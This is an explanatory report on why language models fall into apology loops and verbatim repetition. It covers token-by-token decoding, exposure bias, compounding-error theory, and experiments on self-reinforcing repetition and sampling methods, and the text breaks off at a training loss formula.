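# Apology loops and self-reinforcing repetition in language models

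## How a chat model's own words become its input

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. It chooses each piece based on everything written so far, including its own output, so any sentence it has repeated or mistake it has made becomes part of the input for what comes next. In an apology loop, a model admits a flaw, promises or attempts a correction, and produces the flaw again, at least twice. One explanation is that the first error makes later ones more likely. A rival explanation is that the model would have made the same error at every attempt, whatever the conversation contained.

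In an invented example, a librarian asks a chat assistant for a one-sentence notice about a closure on Friday and says it must not contain the word "unfortunately". The assistant writes, "Unfortunately, the library will be closed on Friday." When she points out the mistake, the assistant says she is right, apologizes for using "unfortunately", and offers a corrected notice, which begins "Unfortunately, the library". She objects again. The assistant apologizes at greater length, promises that this version leaves out "unfortunately", and begins the notice the same way for the third time.

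### One token at a time

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, a process called autoregressive generation. The basic procedure has no separate step that compares a finished sentence with the librarian's instruction, so the instruction can affect the output only through the probabilities.

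The probability of a whole text is a product of these single steps:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". The general factor, p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), is the probability of token t given all the tokens before it, which are its context. Suppose the model assigns "The" a probability of 0.3 as the first word of the notice, "library" 0.8 after "The", and "will" 0.5 after "The library". The opening "The library will" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12.

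*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) derives this factorisation from the chain rule, which holds for any probability distribution over sequences, so the formula cannot show that one error makes later errors more likely. If an earlier error does have that effect, it would have to act through the context to the right of the bar.

The network delivers probabilities, and something still has to choose. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability. Sampling draws at random, so that a token with a probability of 30% comes up in about 30% of draws. Most systems that sample also have a temperature, written τ here, which divides every score by τ before the softmax. The effect is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the total is one again. For the first word of the librarian's notice, with invented numbers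 and only three candidates:

| Next token | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfortunately | 60% | 78% |
| The | 30% | 20% |
| We | 10% | 2% |

At τ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the right-hand column. Greedy decoding would produce "Unfortunately" every time, while at τ = 2 its probability would drop to about 47%. The scores are the same in all of these cases, and the temperature changes only how often the model picks a lower-scoring word. Barolo notes that some newer models, such as GPT-5, no longer let users change this setting.

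Sampling also risks drawing implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that the long tail of these tokens holds 3% of the probability at each step, so the chance of drawing at least one over 500 tokens is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or very nearly one. He claims that a single such token derails everything after it, because the model conditions on it. He does not test this, and a model might just as well recover.

### What the model reads at the next turn

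A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives one long string of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes how a software library joins the list of messages into this string, usually with special tokens that mark where each user or assistant turn begins. These markers are a convention and can differ even between models built from the same base model, as they do for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. For many models, the string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If a programmer leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, because it continues whatever text it receives.

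The model also carries no private memory from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes developers sending the full conversation history with every request by default, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text request as independent and stateless. (Anthropic's message threads feature, in beta, can keep the conversation on Anthropic's servers.) So when the assistant starts on the third notice, it reads a transcript that contains "unfortunately" five times: once in the request, twice in flawed notices and twice in apologies. The network's attention mechanism, which computes how much each earlier token should contribute to the next prediction, can draw on all five.

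An ordinary autoregressive model normally cannot delete a word it has already written, as a person typing could. Diffusion models fill in a stretch of text over several passes and can change words they chose earlier. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one such model answering a question that required the answer before the reasoning. Midway through the process, the model's top prediction was 9, which was wrong, but the answer changed to 8 as the reasoning further down the text took shape. In other cases, the model settled on an early answer and did not revise it.

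*Reviser* (2026) describes an experimental autoregressive model with a delete action. When the experimenters inserted a stray token copied from a few positions away, the model deleted it about 80% of the time if the same token was also among the four tokens to its left, and about 30% of the time otherwise. The paper interprets these deletions as local clean-up, not as evidence of better text.

The assistant can't delete "Unfortunately"; it can only write more. An apology adds text to the context, which may change what comes next. It might make the word less likely because it repeats the instruction, or more likely because it repeats the word. The apology doesn't change the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and turn a context into probabilities. Aboulalaâ treats them as fixed once training ends. If the librarian closes the chat and opens a new one, the transcript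 is empty and the weights are the same as before the first apology.

An apology is a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a 2026 comparison of how models respond when users disagree with them, found an explicit apology in 32.7% of replies. Of those apologetic replies, 58.7% kept the original claim, which is not much lower than the 68.1% of replies without an apology that did so. These figures don't measure failures, since a model should keep its claim when the user is mistaken.

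A base model is a network that has completed only the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. It completes text and does not follow instructions, so it may well continue a question with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example requests paired with good responses, then adjust it so that it is more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. This stage changes the weights, but it finishes before the librarian types anything.

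A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models are given extra training to write long chains of thought, largely through rewards for correct final answers. The steps are tokens in the context like any others, so the answer depends on them, and a mistake in them can enter the context before the user sees any text.

### Three things that people call loops

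A verbatim loop is output that repeats the same words repeatedly. Aboulalaâ gives "I see I see ..." as the typical product of greedy decoding, and says it happens because the context shifts to favour the choice already made. He offers no experiment to support this, but others have found a self-reinforcement effect, in which a sentence becomes more probable the more often it has appeared in the context.

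In an apology loop, the same flaw keeps returning, though the wording may change. The loop can occur within a single reply. The blog essay *Strange Habits of LLMs* (2026) describes a coding session in which ChatGPT wrote that it should avoid something, did it, pointed out the mistake and tried again, five times before the reply ended. Escalating self-criticism is a different pattern, in which the model's remarks about itself grow harsher from turn to turn, as in the reports about Google's Gemini, whether or not a particular flaw returns.

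These cases may not all have the same mechanism. A model that copies its last sentence has a very probable next token at every step. A model that writes a fresh apology and then repeats the same wrong word is not copying the whole passage, so an explanation of verbatim loops may not apply to it. The essay about ChatGPT gives more than one cause: training data had made the dollar sign the most probable next token despite an instruction against it, and each failed attempt then made the wrong pattern even more likely. Both explanations are reasonable, but a single episode cannot show how much each cause contributed, or whether both were present.

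### Feedback or standing cause

This report calls the two causes in that essay feedback and a standing cause, because most of the evidence on loops depends on distinguishing them. In feedback, an earlier error in the context raises the probability of a later one. A standing cause is a condition, such as a memorised wrong answer, that produces the error at every attempt, whatever the model wrote before.

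A constant cause can produce a convincing apology loop on its own. Suppose "Unfortunately" has a 60% chance of opening the notice at every attempt, and nothing in the conversation changes that chance. After a first failure, the chance of two more in a row is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. More than a third of the librarians who saw a first failure and complained after each one would therefore get the full loop, even though no error made another more likely.

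Statistics on large numbers of chats can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of all requests are hard, with a 90% error rate at every attempt, and half are easy, with a 10% error rate. The overall error rate is 50%, but the rate among attempts that directly follow an error is 82%, because most errors occur on hard requests. Someone comparing these rates could wrongly conclude that errors cause more errors, when the error rate in this example depends only on the request's difficulty.

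A tester can separate the two explanations by changing the earlier output, keeping the task fixed, and seeing whether the error rate changes. The librarian's case would need two transcripts of equal length, each containing an earlier notice about some other closure, with "unfortunately" in only one of the notices. Both transcripts end with the same request for the Friday notice, and the tester runs each many times. If the word appears in 60% of the replies either way, its presence in the earlier notice made no difference, and the cause lies elsewhere. If it appears in 60% of the replies without the earlier "unfortunately" and 85% with it, feedback accounts for the extra 25 points, and the other 60 need another explanation. Both causes can easily contribute, in proportions that differ from task to task.

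A tester can plant a mistake in a chat model's earlier turns because the model does not verify who wrote the transcript. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's output. However, Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject text supplied as the beginning of the current reply. An outside tester can therefore plant a mistake in a previous turn with those models, but not in the reply in progress, which is where the five failed attempts in the ChatGPT anecdote occurred.

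Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a test of this kind on a simple task in which the model keeps a running sum of numbers it looks up in a list. They wrote the model's earlier answers for it and made a chosen share of them wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as that share rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at that turn was lower than at the start, so a long context lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. Comparing different histories at the same turn separates this effect from feedback, which a comparison of late turns with early ones would not have done.

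Experiments that edit a model's earlier words also need a control for the edit. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 wrong answers in which further claims followed the first wrong fact, replaced that fact with the correct one and let the models continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact helped about as much, so the original wording apparently mattered for some reason beyond its being false. When asked for the fact separately, the models got it right on only 2 of the 111 items, so the first error probably came from a lasting gap in their knowledge. The study is small and uses obscure questions, so its findings may not hold elsewhere.

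The test is harder to run on agents, which are models that act through tools as well as write. If an agent has saved a wrong figure to a file, correcting the transcript does not correct the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) objects that the work establishing self-conditioning used planted histories with no environment behind them, so it could not separate the record of an error from its consequences. An agent may still use the bad file after its transcript is cleaned, and its next mistake would then come from the file, even though its context held no trace of the first one.

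## What theory predicts about errors that lead to more errors

The worry that a model's mistakes might lead to more mistakes is older than chat assistants, and it comes from a difference between how developers train a language model and how people use it. During training, the model predicts each next token of a text that a person wrote, and it always sees the person's earlier words, even where it would have chosen different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If the training text reads "The library will be closed on Friday" and the model would have begun with "Unfortunately", training corrects that prediction and moves on to the word after "The". The model gets no practice at continuing from its own bad start, which it has to do when someone uses it.

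### Training on other people's words

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) warned that early mistakes can grow quickly because they may put the model in a situation it never met in training. Its remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly gives the model either the correct previous token or the model's own prediction at each step of a training sequence, and uses the predictions more often as training goes on. On image captioning, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing the model's predictions with random words also raised the score, to 29.2, so some of the gain probably had little to do with the model practising on its own mistakes.

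Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) gave the mismatch its usual name, exposure bias, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They also noticed a flaw in scheduled sampling, which keeps the same target word at each position whatever the model has written so far. If the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" a second time. Scheduled sampling, which was meant to reduce accumulating errors, could therefore teach the model to repeat itself. Their own method has the model write whole passages and rewards it for their quality. In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) argued mathematically that scheduled sampling is an inconsistent learning method, meaning that it may not learn the true distribution even with unlimited data.

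Some researchers doubt that teacher forcing is at fault. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats exposure bias as a question of how well a model generalizes to sequences it has not seen. On that view, a model that handles odd sentences written by people might also handle its own.

### Where the square comes from

Imitation learning is the study of machines that learn by copying an expert, for example a program that learns to steer from a human driver. Its simplest method trains the learner only on situations that the expert reached, just as teacher forcing does with text. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound under this method, with a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate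 the result:

cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + T²e

Here T is the number of steps, the penalty at each step is at most 1, and e is the learner's error rate in situations the expert would reach.

The factor of T² arises because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. The learner's error rate of e applies only on the expert's path. With no assumed limit on the damage after it leaves that path, in the worst case it gets every later step wrong and never returns.

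Errors can grow quadratically. Suppose a model copies a yes or no from step to step and flips it by mistake 1% of the time. After a flip, every answer is wrong until another flip undoes it. Over 100 steps, the model makes one flip on average but gives about 29 wrong answers, which agrees with a formula that Ross and colleagues quote to show that such growth is possible. The bound is uninformative at this length because it allows 100² × 0.01 = 100 wrong answers, one at every step.

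Ross and colleagues also give a condition under which the growth is only linear. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The extra cost is then at most uTe, and u stays small when the expert can get back on track within a few steps. Here e is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches, so it already includes any rise in errors after a first mistake. Their training method keeps this rate low by having the expert give the correct action in those situations. For a language model, someone would have to supply the right next word after the model's own bad ones.

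Even without such help, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's need not grow with the square of the length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners that train with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models, and use the same parameters at every step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner is flexible enough to represent the expert, the gap for a given number of demonstrations grows only linearly with length. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. Human writing seems closer to the second case, since most sentences could continue in several ways. In simplified tests on text generation, Foster and colleagues found that performance depended little on length, though the results were less clear-cut than the theory.

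### How much exposure bias matters in practice

If exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after a human opening than after one of its own. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a model they trained on Wikipedia articles. Human openings of 20 to 60 tokens improved the scores by only about 1%, and the gap did not widen with length. Scrambling the word order of the human openings had a larger effect. The intact versions did 6% better than the scrambled ones at 20 tokens and 10% better at 60. The harm from scrambling faded as the model kept writing, an effect the researchers call self-recovery.

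Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens, and measured how much its probabilities differed from those of a second model, which stood in for an ideal writer. They report that the accumulated error grew almost quadratically. With ordinary sampling, it was 39% higher than it would have been if errors had not compounded. With greedy decoding, the excess was 61% in the results table but above 70% in a figure caption. Greedy output was also far more repetitive.

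An excess of 61% means 1.6 times the minimum. In the worst case the theory allows, a passage of several hundred tokens would have several hundred times the minimum. Arora and colleagues therefore measured real accumulation, but far less than this worst case.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. He and colleagues scored short stretches of sampled text, and they acknowledge that a model that completely ignored its context would pass their test. Arora and colleagues looked at longer text and included greedy decoding, which is prone to loops. Neither study isolates the effect of an earlier mistake, because neither used tasks with a right answer and a model's own writing differs from a person's in more ways than its errors.

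### LeCun's formula

A simpler and more pessimistic argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes it from his slides. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially with length. At an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time.

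The slide states the assumption that errors are independent. It also assumes, without stating it, that an answer that has left the set of correct answers can never return to it. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might instead correct itself.

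The formula assumes only that the chance of an error is e at each step as long as everything before it is correct, which is a weaker condition than full independence. What the model does after its first error doesn't matter, because the answer already counts as wrong. The formula can therefore hold with strong feedback or with none, so it doesn't show that errors lead to more errors, although people often use it to argue that they do.

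If a task has 100 steps and a 1% error rate at each step, then without feedback 37% of runs are error-free and the average number of errors is one. If the rate instead jumps to 10% after the first error and stays there, 37% of runs are still error-free, but the average rises to about 4.3 errors. The probability that a run reaches step t without an error is 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, so the overall chance of an error at that step is 0.10 − 0.09 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹. Summing this over 100 steps gives 10 − 9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 4.3.

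Recovery changes the result a great deal. Suppose that after each step at the higher rate, the model has a 20% chance of dropping back to 1%, so that a bad spell lasts five steps on average. The expected number of errors falls from 4.3 to 1.4. The difference grows with length:

| Steps | Runs with no error | Average errors, constant 1% | Average errors, 10% after the first | Average errors, 10% with recovery |
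|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 91 | 14 |

Without recovery, increasing the length from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of errors by about 31. After that, errors accumulate at a rate that approaches 10 per 100 steps, because the error rate in this example cannot rise above 10%. With recovery, the total number of errors stays roughly proportional to length.

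*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser standard than a perfect answer, counting an output as acceptable if it falls within a chosen distance of the reference, such as a certain number of failed tests for a piece of code. If one error in 100 steps is tolerable, 74% of runs pass when the error rate stays at 1% per step, but only 41% pass if the first error raises the rate to 10% for good. The feedback lowers the share of acceptable runs even though it doesn't affect the share of perfect ones.

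### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the idea that every token carries the same risk. They separate a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, from the many that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens and e_non, the error rate for the rest, is close to zero. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the others are safe, it is correct 82% of the time, against 0.004% when every token carries that risk.

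The reply depends on k, the number of key tokens, growing more slowly than the length of the answer. If an answer ten times as long still has 20 key tokens, the figure stays at 82%, but with 200 it drops to 13%. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stayed fixed, the decay would be slower but still exponential. They hypothesize that k grows more slowly than the answer, and say that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

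They also accept that some errors can lead to more. After a mistake on a key token, they expect the model to continue with fluent text that is consistent with the mistake and therefore wrong. This might describe an assistant that defends an invented date better than it describes one that keeps writing "unfortunately".

The formula is also less accurate when answers differ in difficulty, even without feedback. Suppose half of all answers carry no risk and the other half have a 2% error rate at every step. The average rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step answers contain no errors, compared with 37% if every answer had a 1% rate. The failures all occur in the harder half, where a persistent cause raises the error rate at every step.

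*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats errors as permanent, proposing a training method on the premise that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. A model can't delete tokens it has already written, but it can write a correction after them, and anyone who reads only the final answer gets the corrected version. If recovery in the example, which has a 20% chance, also repaired the answer, the share of runs with a correct answer would settle at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the task was.

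Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, treats this as an empirical question. Miranda accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and permanent in systems that work with a verifier, a program that checks the model's output. If a model with recoverable errors fits the data better, LeCun's formula describes those systems poorly. This framing seems right, but a correction can repair the answer and still leave the mistake in the context, so a good final answer does not prove that the error rate has gone back down.

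### Repetition as a Markov chain

Verbatim loops have a theory of their own. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, start with a much simpler generator than a real language model. It chooses each word by looking only at the word before it, which makes it a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. A table B holds the probabilities, with one row for each current word and one column for each possible next word. Their measure of how readily the generator repeats itself is

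R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

The sum runs over loop lengths k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The term tr(B²ᵏ) is the chance of returning to the starting word after 2k steps, added up over all starting words. Those 2k steps are enough for two rounds of a loop of k words. ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word.

Greedy decoding leaves one successor for each word, so ζn equals 1 and R can grow without limit. A generator with a finite vocabulary and one fixed successor for every word must either stop or return to a word it has already used, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. Sampling can break the cycle by choosing a different successor.

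Fu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to "high-inflow" words, which many other words predict with high probability. Merging high-inflow pairs into single vocabulary items reduced repetition in their translation and language-modelling experiments. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) casts doubt on inflow as the cause. Its analysis led to at least one token in the top tenth for inflow in 12 of the 13 models it could compare. But common words tend to have high inflow, and the apparent preference for high-inflow tokens disappeared when they were compared with tokens of similar frequency. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which merging only the high-inflow pairs that repeat in the training data worked as well as merging all of them, while merging a random selection of the same size did not. Repetition in the training text therefore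 seems to be a better explanation than inflow.

A more basic limit of the Markov account is that it cannot produce self-reinforcement, in which each repeat makes the next one more likely. Suppose three words form a loop and each leads to the next with probability 0.9. The chance of another full round is 0.9³, or 73%, and it is still 73% after ten rounds, because the probabilities don't depend on how many rounds came before. At 0.99 per word, the loop would run for about 33 further rounds on average, but all of that repetition would come from the fixed probabilities in the model's table.

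Real models base each prediction on much more than the previous token. Fu and colleagues account for this by letting the table differ slightly at each step, and they prove that their measure then probably stays close to its original value. The proof requires the differences to be small, independent of one another and zero on average. These conditions fail if a model becomes more likely to copy a sentence each time the sentence appears, because its probabilities then keep shifting in the same direction. The result therefore doesn't cover repetition driven by the earlier text.

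### The size of the feedback

Theory can establish that runaway error is possible, and that it requires later errors to become likelier after earlier ones, with recovery too slow to bring the rate back down. It does not supply the numbers. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) puts the unknown into a single coefficient, c, the amount by which each expected earlier error raises the chance of a new one. If every step is equally difficult, the error rate at step t is roughly

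qₜ ≈ q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where q is the rate when everything before is correct. Take q as 1%. With c at zero, the rate at step 100 is still 1%. With c at 0.02 it is about 7%, and with c at 0.05 the formula gives 125%, which is impossible. The paper limits the formula to probabilities below one and presents it as a qualitative approximation, without fitting either number to data. A difference of three percentage points in c separates a moderate problem from a complete breakdown, and nothing in the mathematics favours one value over the other.

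A rising error rate is not enough to estimate c. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an "accuracy cliff" on repetitive tasks, where errors accumulate faster than they would if they were independent once the output reaches a length somewhere between about 10 and 300. The paper models this with equations from the physics of magnets, in which errors at different positions influence each other. It rules out limited context length as the main cause, since models can read far longer texts. But accuracy can fall with length well before the context is full, as it did in the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, so length alone could explain part of the cliff. Estimating c requires a same-step comparison like the one in that test.

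## Experiments on repeated sentences

Feedback is easiest to measure when the earlier text is just a repeated sentence. An experimenter can put the sentence in the context once, ten times or a hundred times and measure the probability that the model gives to another copy, without having to decide what counts as an error. But these experiments cover verbatim loops, so they are relevant to apology loops only to the extent that those also involve copying.

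### Loops in GPT-2

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the large version of GPT-2 (762 million weights) the openings of web pages and let it continue for up to 200 tokens. They tested several methods for choosing tokens, generating 5,000 passages with each. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times.

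| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Greedy decoding looped in nearly three out of four passages. Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability, looped less often, but still about 100 times as often as people did. In one example, beam search continued a story about unicorns in the Andes by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over.

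Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A value of 12 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Human writing is therefore much less probable, token by token, than the text that greedy decoding produces. Holtzman and colleagues suspect this is because people avoid stating the obvious. Sampling from all tokens hardly ever produces loops, but it picks so many unlikely tokens that the text often stops making sense.

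They proposed nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, as a solution. At each step, it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to total 1, and draws a token from the set. In the librarian's case, "Unfortunately" (60%) and "The" (30%) together reach a threshold of 0.9, so "We" is discarded and the chances of the other two become 67% and 33%. The set may contain only one token when that token has nearly all the probability, or about a thousand when the probability is widely spread.

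In the same paper, Holtzman and colleagues reported an early observation of feedback. The probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including phrases made of random tokens. The Markov chain that Fu and colleagues analysed could not behave like this. Holtzman and colleagues only illustrated the effect and did not measure it across large sets of sentences.

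### One sentence, a hundred times

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the probabilities a language model assigns to repeated sentences. They trained a model with 750 million weights on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (Wikitext-103, a corpus of books, and random draws from the model's vocabulary) and repeated each one up to 100 times. They recorded the probability of every token in every copy, without having the model generate any of the text.

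They used three measures, which are easiest to follow on a small example. Take the sentence "I love oranges." as four tokens, with invented probabilities:

| Token | In the first copy | In the second copy | Top choice in the second copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 0.20 | No |
| love | 0.02 | 0.55 | Yes |
| oranges | 0.01 | 0.60 | Yes |
| . | 0.40 | 0.35 | Yes |

The average token probability, which is the mean of a column, rises from 0.12 to 0.425. The second measure is the share of tokens whose probability is higher than in the first copy, here three out of four. The winner rate is the share of tokens whose probability has risen and that are also the model's top choice. It is 50% here because "I" is not the top choice and the full stop's probability has not risen. Of the three measures, the winner rate is the closest to what greedy decoding would do.

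After a single repetition, more than 90% of tokens in all three sources had a higher probability than before. As the copies accumulated, all three measures rose almost without interruption until they levelled off. This self-reinforcement effect also appeared in a loop that the model had produced on its own by greedy decoding, about a crater "located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". The probability of "located" rose as the loop continued.

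Repetition had a stronger effect on sentences that were more probable at the start. Xu and colleagues split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, and the groups with higher initial probabilities rose to higher levels. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it tends to write the kind of sentence that is most prone to repetition.

Repeated sentences in the training data could explain very little of this behavior, since only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the sentence just before them.

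### Copying without meaning

The random sentences are the most informative part of the experiment. One of them begins "fría backed rounds Manganiello". No memorised fact or habit of style makes "Manganiello" likely after "rounds", so the rise in its probability must come from the earlier copy in the context. Copying therefore doesn't depend on the sentence being true, grammatical or sensible, and a model that copies nonsense could presumably also copy a mistake.

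In Xu and colleagues' model, random sentences had a weaker effect than real ones. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the test on two families of larger models, OPT (up to 30 billion weights) and LLaMA (up to 65 billion). After ten repetitions, even random sentences had a probability close to 1. They suggest that the results differ because these models are larger and were trained on far more text. As they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

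Adding copies also makes the context longer, which could change the probabilities by itself. A further test by Yan and colleagues helps to rule this out. They repeated a sentence of random tokens 20 times, but kept only a few positions fixed and filled the others with new random tokens each time. With two neighbouring tokens fixed, the probability of the second after the first rose from about zero to 0.4 within several repetitions. With other tokens between them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance hardly mattered. Fixing more tokens made the effect stronger without changing the amount of text, so length cannot explain that difference.

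This resembles an apology loop more closely than copying whole sentences does. If every corrected notice in the librarian's transcript follows a phrase like "Here is the new version" and starts with "Unfortunately", the link between the phrase and the word could grow stronger even if each apology is worded differently. However, the models in the experiment weren't instructed to avoid any token, so the results don't show whether this link would outweigh the librarian's instruction.

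Repetition can also cause errors even when nothing in the context is wrong. Yan and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by five solved examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always D. On questions where D was right, accuracy rose from 60% with ordinary examples to 77%. On the other questions, it fell from 64% to 58%. If the example answers had been wrong as well as identical, a tester might have blamed the extra mistakes on the wrong answers rather than the repetition. Experiments that plant errors in the context therefore need to check whether the new error is a copy of the old one.

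### How a loop ends

Self-reinforcement makes another copy more likely, but whether the loop continues also depends on how the program picks tokens. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, sampling completes another copy with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and the loop would run for about half a copy more on average. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the probability of another copy is 0.90, and the loop would run for about nine and a half more copies on average.

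If each token's probability never rises above 0.99, the chance of sampling another 50 copies of a ten-token sentence is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so sampling eventually breaks the loop. Once a different token appears, the text no longer matches the earlier copies, and the model becomes less likely to produce the next word of the loop. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why He and colleagues, who sampled their text, saw models recover from bad openings.

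Greedy decoding may never leave the loop. It always picks the most likely token, so it never takes the 1% option, and it would stay in the loop even if each repeated token had a probability of only 0.4, as long as every alternative were less likely. It leaves only if another token becomes more likely than the loop's token at some position, and self-reinforcement makes that less likely with each copy.

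Most systems that sample also discard unlikely tokens, which can remove the model's chance of leaving a loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only one token whenever that token has a probability of 0.9 or more. A sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99 then repeats with certainty, whereas sampling from all tokens would break the repetition about one time in ten. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to avoid loops, can therefore make a loop permanent once it has started.

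Chen and Wang measured how often this happens by repeating sentences and other short pieces of text up to 200 times in eleven models. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the pieces, depending on the model, had no exit at any position during the last ten repetitions. When the models sampled from all tokens, every piece always had an exit.

Even when a model can sample a token that would end a loop, that token may be too unlikely to make much difference. The researchers had two of the models write lists, tables and similar structured text of up to 3,000 tokens. At the recommended settings, which use a temperature of 0.6 and discard unlikely tokens, 59 of 360 outputs from one model and 54 of 360 from the other looped until they hit the limit. At the same temperature with no tokens discarded, the counts were still 53 and 40.

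In theory, sampling from all tokens doesn't guarantee an escape either. If the probability of another copy approached one quickly enough, a loop would have a nonzero chance of never ending. A ceiling below one on that probability, like the one Xu and colleagues saw, rules this out.

### Training against repetition

If self-reinforcement keeps loops going, then training a model to do the reverse should reduce them. Xu and colleagues tried this with a method they call DITTO. They built artificial training texts by repeating a sentence until it filled the model's context of 1,536 tokens, and penalized the model with this loss:

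loss = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ pₙ₋₁|)

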